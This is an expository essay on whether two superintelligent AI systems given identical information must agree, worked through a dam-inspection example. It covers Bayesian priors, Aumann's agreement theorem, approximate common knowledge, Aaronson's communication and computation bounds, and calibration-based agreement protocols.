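# Would Two Superintelligent Systems Given the Same Information Agree, and What Would Their Disagreement Mean?

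## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers and probability theorists have long asked whether capable reasoners must draw the same conclusions from the same information. Suppose two advanced AI systems receive the same inspection file on an old dam. One puts the probability that the wall has a hidden crack at 0.6, and the other puts it at 0.14. Since the file is identical, something else must differ: the probabilities the systems held before they opened it, the way they connected its contents to the crack, or the amount of work they did. The owner has to decide whether to drain the reservoir and would want to know which of these explains the disagreement.

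Current systems already show mild versions of this. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had language models forecast real events from collected sources and prices from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. For events that did happen, the models had mostly given lower probabilities than the market, and some had gone much lower than others.

### What counts as superintelligent

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligent system outperforms large groups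 of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody has tested two such systems against each other, so the evidence has to come from theory and from weaker machines.

Both definitions concern performance and don't specify what a system initially considered probable or what it is trying to achieve. Superintelligence also doesn't mean knowing everything, which matters because two reasoners who knew every fact could not disagree about any of them. Genewein and colleagues list limits that such a system would still face: measurements have finite precision, some problems demand too much computation, and no algorithm can settle certain mathematical questions. A reasoner can also observe some facts only through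 their effects. Statisticians call these hidden states, and a crack deep inside a wall is one example. Greater intelligence helps a system interpret the effects, but doesn't let it see the crack directly.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

The standard theory of reasoning under uncertainty represents belief by probabilities. A reasoner's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. A *Bayesian reasoner* moves from one to the other by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

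posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come back positive for people who have the disease as for people who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%, which is still low because the disease is so rare.

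In the dam example, suppose the file holds two pieces of evidence. One is a seepage reading that is three times as likely if the wall is cracked as if it is not (likelihood ratio 3), and the other is a clean scan that is half as likely if the wall is cracked (likelihood ratio 1/2). Suppose also that the two are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once the state of the wall is fixed, neither result makes the other more or less likely. One system starts at even odds of a crack, and the other starts at odds of 1:9, a probability of 0.1.

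| Prior odds of a crack | Seepage reading first | Then the scan | Scan first | Then the seepage reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3:1 (0.75) | 3:2 (0.60) | 1:2 (0.33) | 3:2 (0.60) |
| 1:9 | 1:3 (0.25) | 1:6 (0.14) | 1:18 (0.05) | 1:6 (0.14) |

These are the two answers from the opening case. Both systems multiplied their odds by 3/2 and neither made a mistake, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.14 comes entirely from their different starting odds.

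The order in which a Bayesian receives evidence does not affect the final probabilities, although the intermediate ones can be quite different. Jacobs (2025) proves this in general in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*. A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each possibility by a weight for the evidence and then rescales the results so that they add up to one, and numbers can be multiplied in any order. In one of the paper's examples, two yearly bird counts move the estimated share of robins from 0.25 to 0.387 and then to 0.343. Using the counts in the opposite order also gives a final figure of 0.343. Order can affect what people conclude, however. In another of Jacobs's examples, Bob seems kind if we read "Alice is sick" and then "Bob visits Alice", but if the sentences are reversed, he may have made Alice ill. Trained neural networks can be sensitive to order as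 well.

The result applies only when the reasoner takes the evidence as certain. Sometimes experience only shifts a probability, as when a trusted columnist's opinion changes how likely a reader thinks a claim is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases by resetting the probability of the uncertain claim and adjusting the reasoner's other probabilities to fit. If one experience resets the claim to 0.4 and another resets it to 0.8, the reasoner ends with whichever value came last. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, think this is a fault to repair, because a reader who has seen two columns has the same information whichever came first and so should end with the same opinion. They use this requirement to select a formula for combining one's own probability with another person's.

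Independence also matters a good deal in the dam example. Neyman points out that a patient with five test results can combine them easily if the tests are independent, but will overreact if a false positive on one makes a false positive on another more likely. Suppose the file held two inspectors' reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Two systems that both started at even odds on the crack could still disagree after reading them. A system that treats the reports as independent moves to 9:1, or 0.9, while a system that suspects the second inspector of copying the first stops at 3:1, or 0.75.

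So a prior has to include more than a starting probability for the hypothesis. It also covers how likely each possible piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and how the pieces depend on one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a field researcher sees a hundred ravens, all black. The rules of probability alone allow the probability that the next one is black to go up or down, depending on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can know the likelihoods, for instance from a test's measured error rates, and any remaining disagreement about what the result shows then comes from how probable the hypothesis and the data seemed beforehand. The old letters and half-legible drawings in a dam file don't come with known likelihoods.

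An exact Bayesian's posterior depends only on its prior and its evidence. So if two exact Bayesians reach different posteriors from the same evidence, they started with different priors.

### Three readings of "the same information"

That conclusion is only as useful as the phrase "the same evidence" is clear, and people use the phrase for at least three situations.

In the weakest sense, "the same information" means *the same document*. Both systems have the dam file, but one may have studied thousands of inspection records from dams of this design, and the other none. The posterior from earlier evidence becomes the prior for new evidence, so the starting odds of 1:1 and 1:9 could reflect different past evidence. This is an ordinary kind of disagreement, and the systems could in principle remove it by sharing their records.

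A stronger reading is *the same lifetime of data*, meaning that both systems have received the same data from training onward. Any disagreement must then come from how the systems learn, not from differences in past evidence. For an ideal Bayesian, that means the prior it held before any data arrived. An ordinary neural network has no explicit list of starting probabilities, but its design, starting weights and training details play a comparable part. The distinction between a learning method and a finished model matters here, and Genewein and colleagues draw it when they discuss AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run exactly. They write that a fair comparison sets a trained model against AIXI after AIXI has taken in the same training data. Even AIXI needs a starting point, and it uses a *universal prior*, which gives some weight to every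 computable pattern and more to those with shorter programs.

Taken to its limit, this reading can make agreement trivial. Digital systems can be copied along with their memories, and two such copies will return the same number if they run on the same input with the same random choices. Their agreement adds no evidence about the dam, because the second copy only repeats the first one's computation.

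The most demanding reading of "the same information" is *the same total evidence, fully thought through*. A reasoner can have data without having worked out what follows from it, as Einstein's experience in 1915 shows. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts at a rate Newton's theory did not account for. Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed the observed rate, and he became more confident in relativity without any new observation. Philosophers treat the episode as a puzzle for Bayesian theory, which in its usual form requires certainty about every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian would have seen the consequence at once. One reasoner with one body of evidence can therefore assign a theory different probabilities on different days.

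More intelligence shrinks this gap but doesn't close it. Exact Bayesian calculation means adding up over an enormous space of possibilities, with one dimension for each kind of evidence. Neyman therefore calls it computationally intractable, and working statisticians approximate it. Mathematics provides a clear example. In 2026 OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow, under a suitable outside force, can break down in finite time. A year earlier, two systems with the same textbooks could reasonably have given that statement different probabilities, and more data about fluids would not have settled whether it was true. A superintelligent system will also have statements it hasn't proved, though they will be harder ones.

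Much of the argument about superintelligent disagreement goes wrong because it switches between these readings. It is easy to show that two systems can disagree about a shared document, but far harder to show that they could still disagree after a shared lifetime of data and unlimited thought. In that case, only a difference in their priors could explain the disagreement.

### Probability, answer and action

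Two systems can disagree in the probability they assign to a claim, the answer they return, or the action they recommend. A difference in one does not imply a difference in the others.

A yes-or-no answer often shows only whether a system's probability is above or below 0.5. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models' forecasts, gives the example of two models that assign 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event, so both answer yes. Two systems at 0.49 and 0.51 hold almost the same view but give contradictory answers. Counting matching answers can therefore hide a large disagreement or make a small one look large. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) describes AI agents that decide whether an online post should stay up. For each agent, it separately records the written reasoning, the decision to keep or remove the post, a profile of the agent's values, and a confidence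 score.

Values matter once someone has to act. In the dam example, both systems might now agree that the probability of a crack is 1/7, and that a cracked wall will give way this winter. Draining the reservoir would lose 10 units' worth of water and power. One system counts a collapse as a loss of 100, so its expected loss from waiting is about 14, and it recommends draining. The other counts a collapse as a loss of 50, so its expected loss from waiting is about 7, and it recommends waiting. The first system recommends draining at any probability above 0.1, the second only above 0.2. More evidence about the wall might bring their recommendations together, but it cannot show that either is mistaken about the crack, because they already agree about it. Systems that disagree about the crack can also give the same advice. If both counted a collapse as a loss of 100, they would both recommend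 draining at the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.14.

In decision theory, a *utility function* represents what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number for how good it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies an agent's final goals with this function. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Greater intelligence therefore need not make two agents' utility functions more alike. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are separate, whereas in living things the two evolved together. Pain, for example, is both information about damage and a reason to avoid it.

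The objection has some force against stories of a brilliant machine with an absurd goal. It is much weaker against the dam case, which only requires the two systems to differ by a factor of two in how bad they consider a collapse. Systems whose knowledge and values developed together, but in different settings, could easily differ by that much. Two ideal agents with identical beliefs could also act differently solely because they weigh near rewards against distant ones differently. Genewein and colleagues observe that no such weighting is uniquely correct for tasks with no fixed end, so even AIXI needs someone to choose its time horizon or discount rate.

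### The short answer

Two superintelligent systems with the same information would not necessarily agree. Mathematics guarantees agreement only under conditions that two separately built systems need not meet. The best-known guarantee, Aumann's theorem of 1976, requires, among other things, that both reasoners share a prior. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, treats it as a modelling assumption that the theorem applies to debates between language models.

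Theorems about ideal and limited reasoners, and philosophical arguments over whether the same evidence can support more than one rational belief, help show how far real systems would fall short of agreement and over what. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers have retrained models with only the random choices or the order of the data changed, or have compared AI systems from different developers.

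## Theorems for reasoners who start from the same prior

Exact Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence can't disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a much less obvious result about reasoners who share a prior but have seen different evidence. Suppose one system has read the dam's seepage gauges and another has read its scans, so they may well assign different probabilities to a crack. Aumann showed that once these probabilities are common knowledge between the systems, they must be equal, even if the systems never share the readings or scans.

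### Common knowledge and the proof

The proof describes what each reasoner knows in terms of *states*, which are the ways the world might be. A reasoner's evidence divides the states into groups, or *cells*. The reasoner learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states inside it apart. The full set of cells is the reasoner's *partition*. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives a simple case. Two reasoners think a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One then learns the stranger's sex, and the other learns whether the stranger is young or old. If the stranger is an old woman, the first reasoner is certain that the stranger is a woman, while the second gives this a probability of 1/2.

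Aumann's theorem allows this disagreement, because the two probabilities are not yet common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two reasoners if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which only requires that everyone knows the fact. For example, every student in a class might know that the instructor will be late but think that nobody else knows. If one student tells the whole class, it becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

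Partitions let us replace the endless chain with a single set of states, C. We start with the first reasoner's cell that contains the true state. We add every cell of the second reasoner that overlaps it, because as far as the first reasoner knows, the second could be in any of them. We then add every cell of the first reasoner that overlaps the enlarged set, and keep alternating between the two reasoners until this adds no new states. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in C. In the stranger example, C contains all four states, so neither the stranger's sex nor the first reasoner's certainty about it is common knowledge.

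Now suppose it is common knowledge that the first reasoner gives some event E the probability q₁ and the second gives it q₂. The first reasoner's posterior must then be q₁ everywhere in C, and C consists of whole cells of that reasoner's partition. Writing p for the shared prior, each such cell D satisfies

p(E and D) = q₁ × p(D)

Adding these equations over all the first reasoner's cells in C gives p(E and C) = q₁ × p(C). The second reasoner's cells also fill C exactly, so the same addition gives p(E and C) = q₂ × p(C). Therefore q₁ = q₂, and both equal the prior probability of E given C.

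The argument relies only on averages. If 40% of the pupils in every class of a school are left-handed, then 40% of the school is left-handed, and no regrouping of the same pupils could make every class 60% left-handed. The common prior matters in the last step, where both sums use the same p. Reasoners with different priors would weight the states differently, so their averages could differ.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

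Aumann's theorem describes reasoners whose posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies how reasoners might reach that state. Two reasoners with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on what the other announces. If each reasoner's partition has finitely many cells, they always end up agreeing.

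An example of Aumann's shows how this works. Suppose the dam's wall is in one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and has a crack in states 1 and 4. System A can tell from its instruments whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. System B can tell from its own whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The true state is 1.

| Announcement | Where the number comes from | What the other system can infer |
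|---|---|---|
| A: 1/2 | One of A's two possible states has a crack | Nothing, since A would announce 1/2 in every state |
| B: 1/3 | One of B's three possible states has a crack | The state is not 4, where B would have announced 1 |
| A: 1/2 | One of states 1 and 2 has a crack | The state is not 3, where A would now have announced 0 |
| B: 1/2 | One of states 1 and 2 has a crack | Nothing more, and the two agree |

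A announces 1/2 twice, but only the second announcement helps B. Once B's announcement of 1/3 has ruled out state 4, A would know that the state was 3 and the wall was sound if it had seen {3, 4}, and it would have announced 0. Since A stays at 1/2, B can rule out state 3, which leaves states 1 and 2.

Before either system spoke, each already knew the other's probability. A knew that B had narrowed the state to {1, 2, 3} and so held 1/3, and B knew that A would hold 1/2 whatever it had seen. Aumann used the example to show that this is not enough to guarantee agreement. B couldn't be sure that A knew B's probability, because in state 3 A would have thought B might be certain of a crack. The announcements supplied the missing knowledge about what each system knew of the other's probability.

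A stays at 1/2 and B moves all the way there from 1/3, instead of the two meeting in the middle. B does this because A's number is evidence of what A's instruments have shown.

The muddy children puzzle, which Aaronson also describes, works in the same way. Two children with mud on their foreheads can each see the other's face but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks any child who knows they are muddy to stand. Neither stands. Each child then realises that the other must see a muddy face, since a child who saw a clean one would have stood. With a hundred muddy children, nothing visible happens for ninety-nine rounds, and then they all stand.

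Exchanges of probabilities can stall in the same way. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number n there is a case in which each reasoner repeats the same probability, different from the other's, for n − 1 steps, and the two agree at step n. Aaronson explains that the process must still end because an informative announcement splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. How many messages and how much computing this takes are separate questions.

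*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that two exact Bayesians with a common prior could produce almost any finite list of probabilities announced in turn. The only exception is a list in which one of them announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately announce the same number. One of the paper's examples runs 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. So a transcript in which two systems stick to 0.6 and 0.14 for a hundred rounds would not prove that their priors differ. It would also be weak evidence for a common prior, because the proof constructs a set of states and a prior to fit whatever transcript it starts from.

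The theory makes a sharper prediction about averages. For an eavesdropper who shares the systems' prior but hears only their announcements, the expected next announcement always equals the last one. After A's first 1/2, the eavesdropper expects B to announce 1/3 in three of the four states and 1 in the other, which averages to 1/2. After B announces 1/3, the eavesdropper expects 1/2, 1/2 or 0 from A, which averages to 1/3. Aaronson's stronger rule, that you should expect your friend's next opinion to equal your own current one, fails here because A holds 1/2 at the start and privately knows that B is about to announce 1/3. But ordinary arguments are odd even by the eavesdropper's version. Friends who disagree about politics usually stay on the same sides after each reply, as any listener could have predicted.

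All of this depends on each reasoner knowing what evidence would have led the other to each number. Aumann illustrates the difficulty with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, then each tosses the coin once. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they compare numbers, each can work out the other's toss and move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, and one head in four also gives 1/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own. To reach the agreement the theorem predicts, they would need a shared prior over the number of tosses and more rounds of comparing probabilities.

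### Agreement can leave evidence unused

Two reasoners can agree on the probability of an event even when their combined evidence would settle whether it occurred. Suppose that A and B each see one private bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and want to know whether the two bits differ. Whatever A sees, the chance that B's bit is different is 1/2, so A announces 1/2, and B learns nothing from it. B announces 1/2 for the same reason. Their probabilities are now equal and common knowledge, and will stay at 1/2 however many times they repeat the announcements. If they had told each other their bits instead, they would have known the answer.

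The dam exchange lost no information, because combining A's and B's instrument readings would also leave states 1 and 2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that a prior chosen at random would almost certainly not produce a case like the two bits. To see why, suppose A's bit is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. B now announces 0.51 if its own bit is 0 and 0.49 if its own bit is 1, so A can infer B's bit from the number and knows the answer.

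This works only if the systems announce exact numbers. If B rounds to the nearest tenth, it announces 0.5 either way and the information is lost again. People and AI systems normally round their estimates, so such losses may be much more common in practice than the theorem implies. Two systems that both put the risk of a crack at "about 50%" would therefore do better to exchange their readings than to rely on their estimates matching.

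### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, so even a small doubt about whether a message arrived breaks it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore replaced knowledge with *p-belief*, which means giving something a probability of at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if some event has happened, such as both systems reading the shared log, and whenever that event happens, each reasoner gives a probability of at least p to the event and at least p to the fact.

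Monderer and Samet showed that posteriors that are common p-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit to 1 − p. His proof, another averaging argument, compares the set of states in which the first reasoner p-believes the shared event with the set in which the second does. The overlap makes up at least a fraction p of each set. If m is the probability of E within the overlap, each reasoner's posterior must lie between pm and pm + (1 − p), so the two posteriors can't differ by more than 1 − p.

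Neeman also showed that no tighter limit holds in general. For p = 0.9, his example has three states with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Suppose the wall has a crack in the first two. System A can tell only whether the third state holds, and system B can tell only whether the first does. In the middle state, A is certain of a crack and B gives it probability 0.9. Each system also gives probability 0.9 to being in the middle state, so their posteriors of 1 and 0.9 are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the most the limit allows.

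Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall with two numbers. Let B stand for a situation that both reasoners can nearly recognise. The first number, δ, limits how far each reasoner's evidence misses B, as a share of B's probability. The second, ε, limits the share of B in which the supposedly common fact is false. If the fact is that the two posteriors have particular values, those values can differ by at most

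(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

provided that 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1. With both errors at 5%, the limit is about 0.14. Unlike the earlier results, which assumed a countable set of states, this one also covers continuous quantities such as water pressure.

The same paper deals with rounding and noise. If it is common knowledge that one posterior lies in one range and the other in another, the ranges must overlap. Two exact Bayesians with a common prior couldn't have common knowledge that one puts the risk of a crack between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other between 0.5 and 0.7. For noisy messages, the limit on disagreement depends on the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the paper's formula guarantees only that the typical final gap on a yes-or-no question (its root mean square) is at most ten points. The actual gap could be much smaller, but a little noise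 weakens the guarantee a good deal.

Two AI systems could come reasonably close to common knowledge by posting their estimates in a log that each knows the other reads, and the operators could check that the log works. The systems would also need good reason to believe that the posted numbers are honest, since Aumann's route to common knowledge requires that they trust each other. They don't need to represent belief with ordinary probabilities. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends the p-belief result to a much wider family of belief measures, some of which only rank possibilities.

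### Loosening the common prior

Aumann's theorem can also apply to reasoners who start from different priors. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* describes two players who assign different probabilities to eight states. The first gives 1/9 to each of the first six states and 1/6 to each of the last two. The second gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. The first player then learns whether the state is among 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 and 8, and the second learns whether it is among 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. Each player considers the states within each of their own groups equally likely, so their posteriors are the same as if both had started with 1/8 on every state, and the theorem applies. Each player's prior differs from that uniform prior only in the total weight it gives to each group, which no longer matters once the player learns which group contains the state.

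Hellman also defines a distance that measures how far a set of posteriors is from fitting any common prior. When the posteriors are common knowledge, they can differ by at most this distance, so reasoners whose priors nearly match can't disagree by much.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, do without a common prior altogether. They give each reasoner a family of conditional probabilities, each of which sets out what the reasoner would believe after learning a particular thing. They then prove that common certainty of the two posteriors makes them equal under these conditions:

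- each reasoner's conditional probabilities fit together by the usual chain rule;
- each reasoner is certain of what its own probabilities are;
- anything a reasoner is certain of, given some information, counts as information it could condition on;
- if the two reasoners had the same information, they would have the same probabilities.

The last condition, *local consistency*, replaces the common prior. It need only hold for the narrowest body of information that both reasoners could have and that is true in the actual state. In one of the paper's examples, Alice starts out certain that the state is a or b, and Bob starts out certain that it is c or d, so their priors don't overlap. But if both learn that the state is a or b, they agree that a has a probability of 1/2.

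Another of their examples shows that a common prior is not always sufficient either. Alice and Bob both start out certain that the state is d. Alice then learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. It can be common certainty that Alice gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0. Neither has broken the rules of probability, because their shared prior gave no weight to a, b or c and so did not settle what to believe once d was ruled out. The third condition is meant to expose such hidden differences. Once Alice's and Bob's certainties count as information, the example violates local consistency, because they would disagree even if both had learned only that the state was b or c. In the same way, two AI systems that had both dismissed a kind of dam failure as impossible could disagree freely about it after it happened.

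Two AI systems would be locally consistent if they returned the same probability whenever they had exactly the same information. Neither this theorem nor Aumann's can show that systems with the same information will agree, because each assumes something close to that and extends it to systems with different information. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. The theorems do not settle the philosophical dispute over whether Harsanyi was right.

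Copies of a single trained model come closest to meeting the conditions. If an operator sends one copy to read the gauges and another to read the scans, they start out identical and differ only in what they have seen since. Each copy can also work out what the other would conclude from a given reading by considering what it would conclude itself. They are still not exact Bayesians, but Aumann's theorem is a sensible first guide to how they ought to behave.

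Of the theorems' conditions, a common prior is the one that separately trained systems most clearly fail to meet. Their data, designs and starting weights usually differ, and nothing in their training gives them the same starting probabilities. Hellman's limit would help only if someone could show that the distance between their priors was small. Greater intelligence should make the other conditions easier to meet, since a more capable system can update more accurately and reason better about what another system knows, but it does not by itself give two systems the same prior. The systems that started at odds of 1:1 and 1:9 and read the same dam file would learn nothing from exchanging estimates if each already knew the other's prior and had interpreted the file in the same way. Each could have predicted the other's estimate exactly, so they would stay at 0.6 and 0.14.

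## Theorems for reasoners with limited time and computation

The exact Bayesians of Aumann's theorem can't disagree about mathematics, whatever their priors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, so every statement implies it, even "1 + 1 = 2". By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An exact Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The ideal reasoner is already certain of everything that follows from its evidence, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

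No physical system is like this. A system that hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably give the claim a probability of 0.1, while another with the same evidence has done the calculation and is certain.

The same thing can happen with the dam. Suppose the file gives the wall's dimensions, materials and water levels. Together with the laws of mechanics, these determine the highest stress in the wall, but calculating it takes a simulation that needs a lot of computation. Two systems with the same prior and the same file could disagree about the stress, and so about the crack, because one ran a finer simulation, and Aumann's theorem doesn't cover such systems.

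### How many messages agreement takes

Exact Bayesians who share a prior but have seen different evidence reach agreement by exchanging estimates, though the exchange can last for any number of steps. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that approximate agreement comes much sooner. Two reasoners take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a crack. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

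1 / (δε²)

messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. For agreement within 0.25 with probability 0.75, it is only 64. The limit doesn't depend on how much either reasoner knows, so two systems that have each read a million inspection records need no more messages than two that have read ten.

The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all possible states of the world. When A announces its estimate, B can combine it with its own evidence. The average square of B's new estimate then exceeds that of A's estimate by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. But estimates between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

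The messages can also be two bits long, with each reasoner announcing just whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an eavesdropper who shares their prior. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in the proof is 3,072. At ε = δ = 0.1, that would be about three million messages, which two computers could exchange easily.

Agreement takes this little communication because the reasoners can agree without sharing all their evidence, as with the two private bits. If each reasoner holds n bits of evidence and the answer depends on all of them in a complicated way, finding the answer to within 0.1 typically takes on the order of n bits of communication.

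The guarantee of agreement with probability 1 − δ is also limited, because Aaronson calculates this probability from the shared prior. If the true state is one that both reasoners considered extremely unlikely, the theorem doesn't rule out a long disagreement. It does show that both reasoners expect to agree when they start the conversation, which, as Aaronson points out, is very unlike most human arguments.

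### How much computing it takes

The theorem counts only the messages, not the computation needed to produce them. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an exact Bayesian has to keep track of 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson therefore looked for a way to imitate the exchange by random sampling.

The method assumes that each reasoner can calculate the quantity in question for any given state, and can draw random samples of the states either of them would consider possible after seeing particular evidence. To interpret B's number, A draws samples of what B may have seen. For each one, A draws samples of what B would think A had seen, and so on, with one level for every message. If each level has K branches and there are R messages, A needs about K^R samples.

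Both reasoners also add a little random noise to their announcements. Without it, a tiny sampling error could push an estimate across a threshold and change the message. With enough samples, these limited reasoners are almost indistinguishable from exact Bayesians, even to an observer with unlimited computing power who sees all the evidence and the whole transcript.

The computing time doesn't grow with the number of possible states, apart from the time each sample takes, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 0.1 this exponent is a billion, before counting constants that make it larger. Even at ε = δ = 0.5, where agreement means very little, the method takes more than 2^36,864 sampling steps. Aaronson conjectured that the exponent could come down to order 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). At ε = δ = 0.1 those would be a million and a thousand, and even 2^1,000 steps are beyond any computer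 that anyone could build, so a superintelligent system couldn't use this method either.

These figures describe one procedure and don't prove that limited reasoners can't agree. Aaronson gave no lower limit on the computation that other methods would need. Much of the computation in this procedure is needed because the reasoners can sample only from what they considered possible at the start, and they have to discard nearly all of those samples as inconsistent with the conversation. Reasoners who could sample directly from the remaining possibilities would probably need much less.

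Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the common prior is the assumption to give up. In one of the paper's examples, Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors, and the children aren't updating a shared prior over all religions. The limit on messages supports Aaronson's conclusion well. The computing result supports it less, because the computation required, though it doesn't grow with the evidence, is more than anyone could carry out.

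### Disagreement about errors

Limited reasoners also know that they make mistakes. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers two agents that would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. An agent's error is the difference between its estimate and the one it would reach with unlimited computation.

Suppose A puts the probability of a crack at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.5. They have exchanged these estimates, and it is common knowledge that neither will change its own. Exact Bayesians with a common prior couldn't disagree like this. Hanson proved that if the two agents agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency conditions, they can disagree like this only if they also disagree, by about as much, about an average error. Roughly, they must have different views on how far one of them tends to be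 wrong.

An average error is the same in every state of the world, whether or not the wall has a crack, so seepage readings and scans are no evidence about it. That is why Hanson's result suggests that missing information is not the root of the disagreement. If A and B differed only because each had seen something the other hadn't, their announcements would make up for the missing information, as they do for exact Bayesians. Their remaining dispute is about the quality of their own calculations. The owner of the dam would make more progress on it by giving both systems a large set of solved problems than by ordering another scan.

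However, Hanson's result assumes a common prior, so it doesn't apply to two systems that started with different odds on the crack. Aaronson notes that it also gives no procedure for two agents who did agree about all such fixed quantities to reach agreement about the crack.

### Calibration instead of Bayesian reasoning

Neither Aaronson's method nor Hanson's theorem is much help to an engineer building a real system. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace Bayesian reasoning with a condition that ordinary software can meet. Their leading example is a doctor working with a diagnostic model. The model was trained on data from many more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the doctor and the model take turns giving a probability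 until the two probabilities are within ε of each other. They later learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient.

The condition is a form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ordinary calibration is a weak requirement. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives 0.1 for everyone is calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell which patients are more likely to have it. Collina and colleagues require the match to hold separately for each round of the conversation and for each number the other party has just given. Among the cases where the doctor gave 0.3 and the model then gave 0.6, 60% of the patients should have the disease. A model that always gave 0.1 would fail this test if the doctor's estimates contained any useful information.

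If both parties meet the condition over enough cases, they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, they agree within 1,000 rounds in 90% of cases. This limit is the same as Aaronson's, and the argument for it is similar. When a calibrated reply differs from the previous number by more than ε, its average squared error is lower by more than ε². Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't go on for long. Longer conversations therefore bring larger gains in accuracy, whereas Aaronson's theorem allows the parties to agree on a number that is badly wrong if their shared prior is wrong.

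The parties can agree sooner about what to do. Suppose they announce only their recommended treatments and judge them by the same utility function. Under a similar calibration condition, each will accept within 1/(εδ) rounds that the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than its own. This bound is 100 rounds when ε = δ = 0.1, and it doesn't increase with the number of possible outcomes.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever the other party is. The method needs no prior. It relies instead on the record of outcomes, because both parties have to fit their predictions to the same events. The result is therefore more promising for separately built AI systems than results that assume a common prior.

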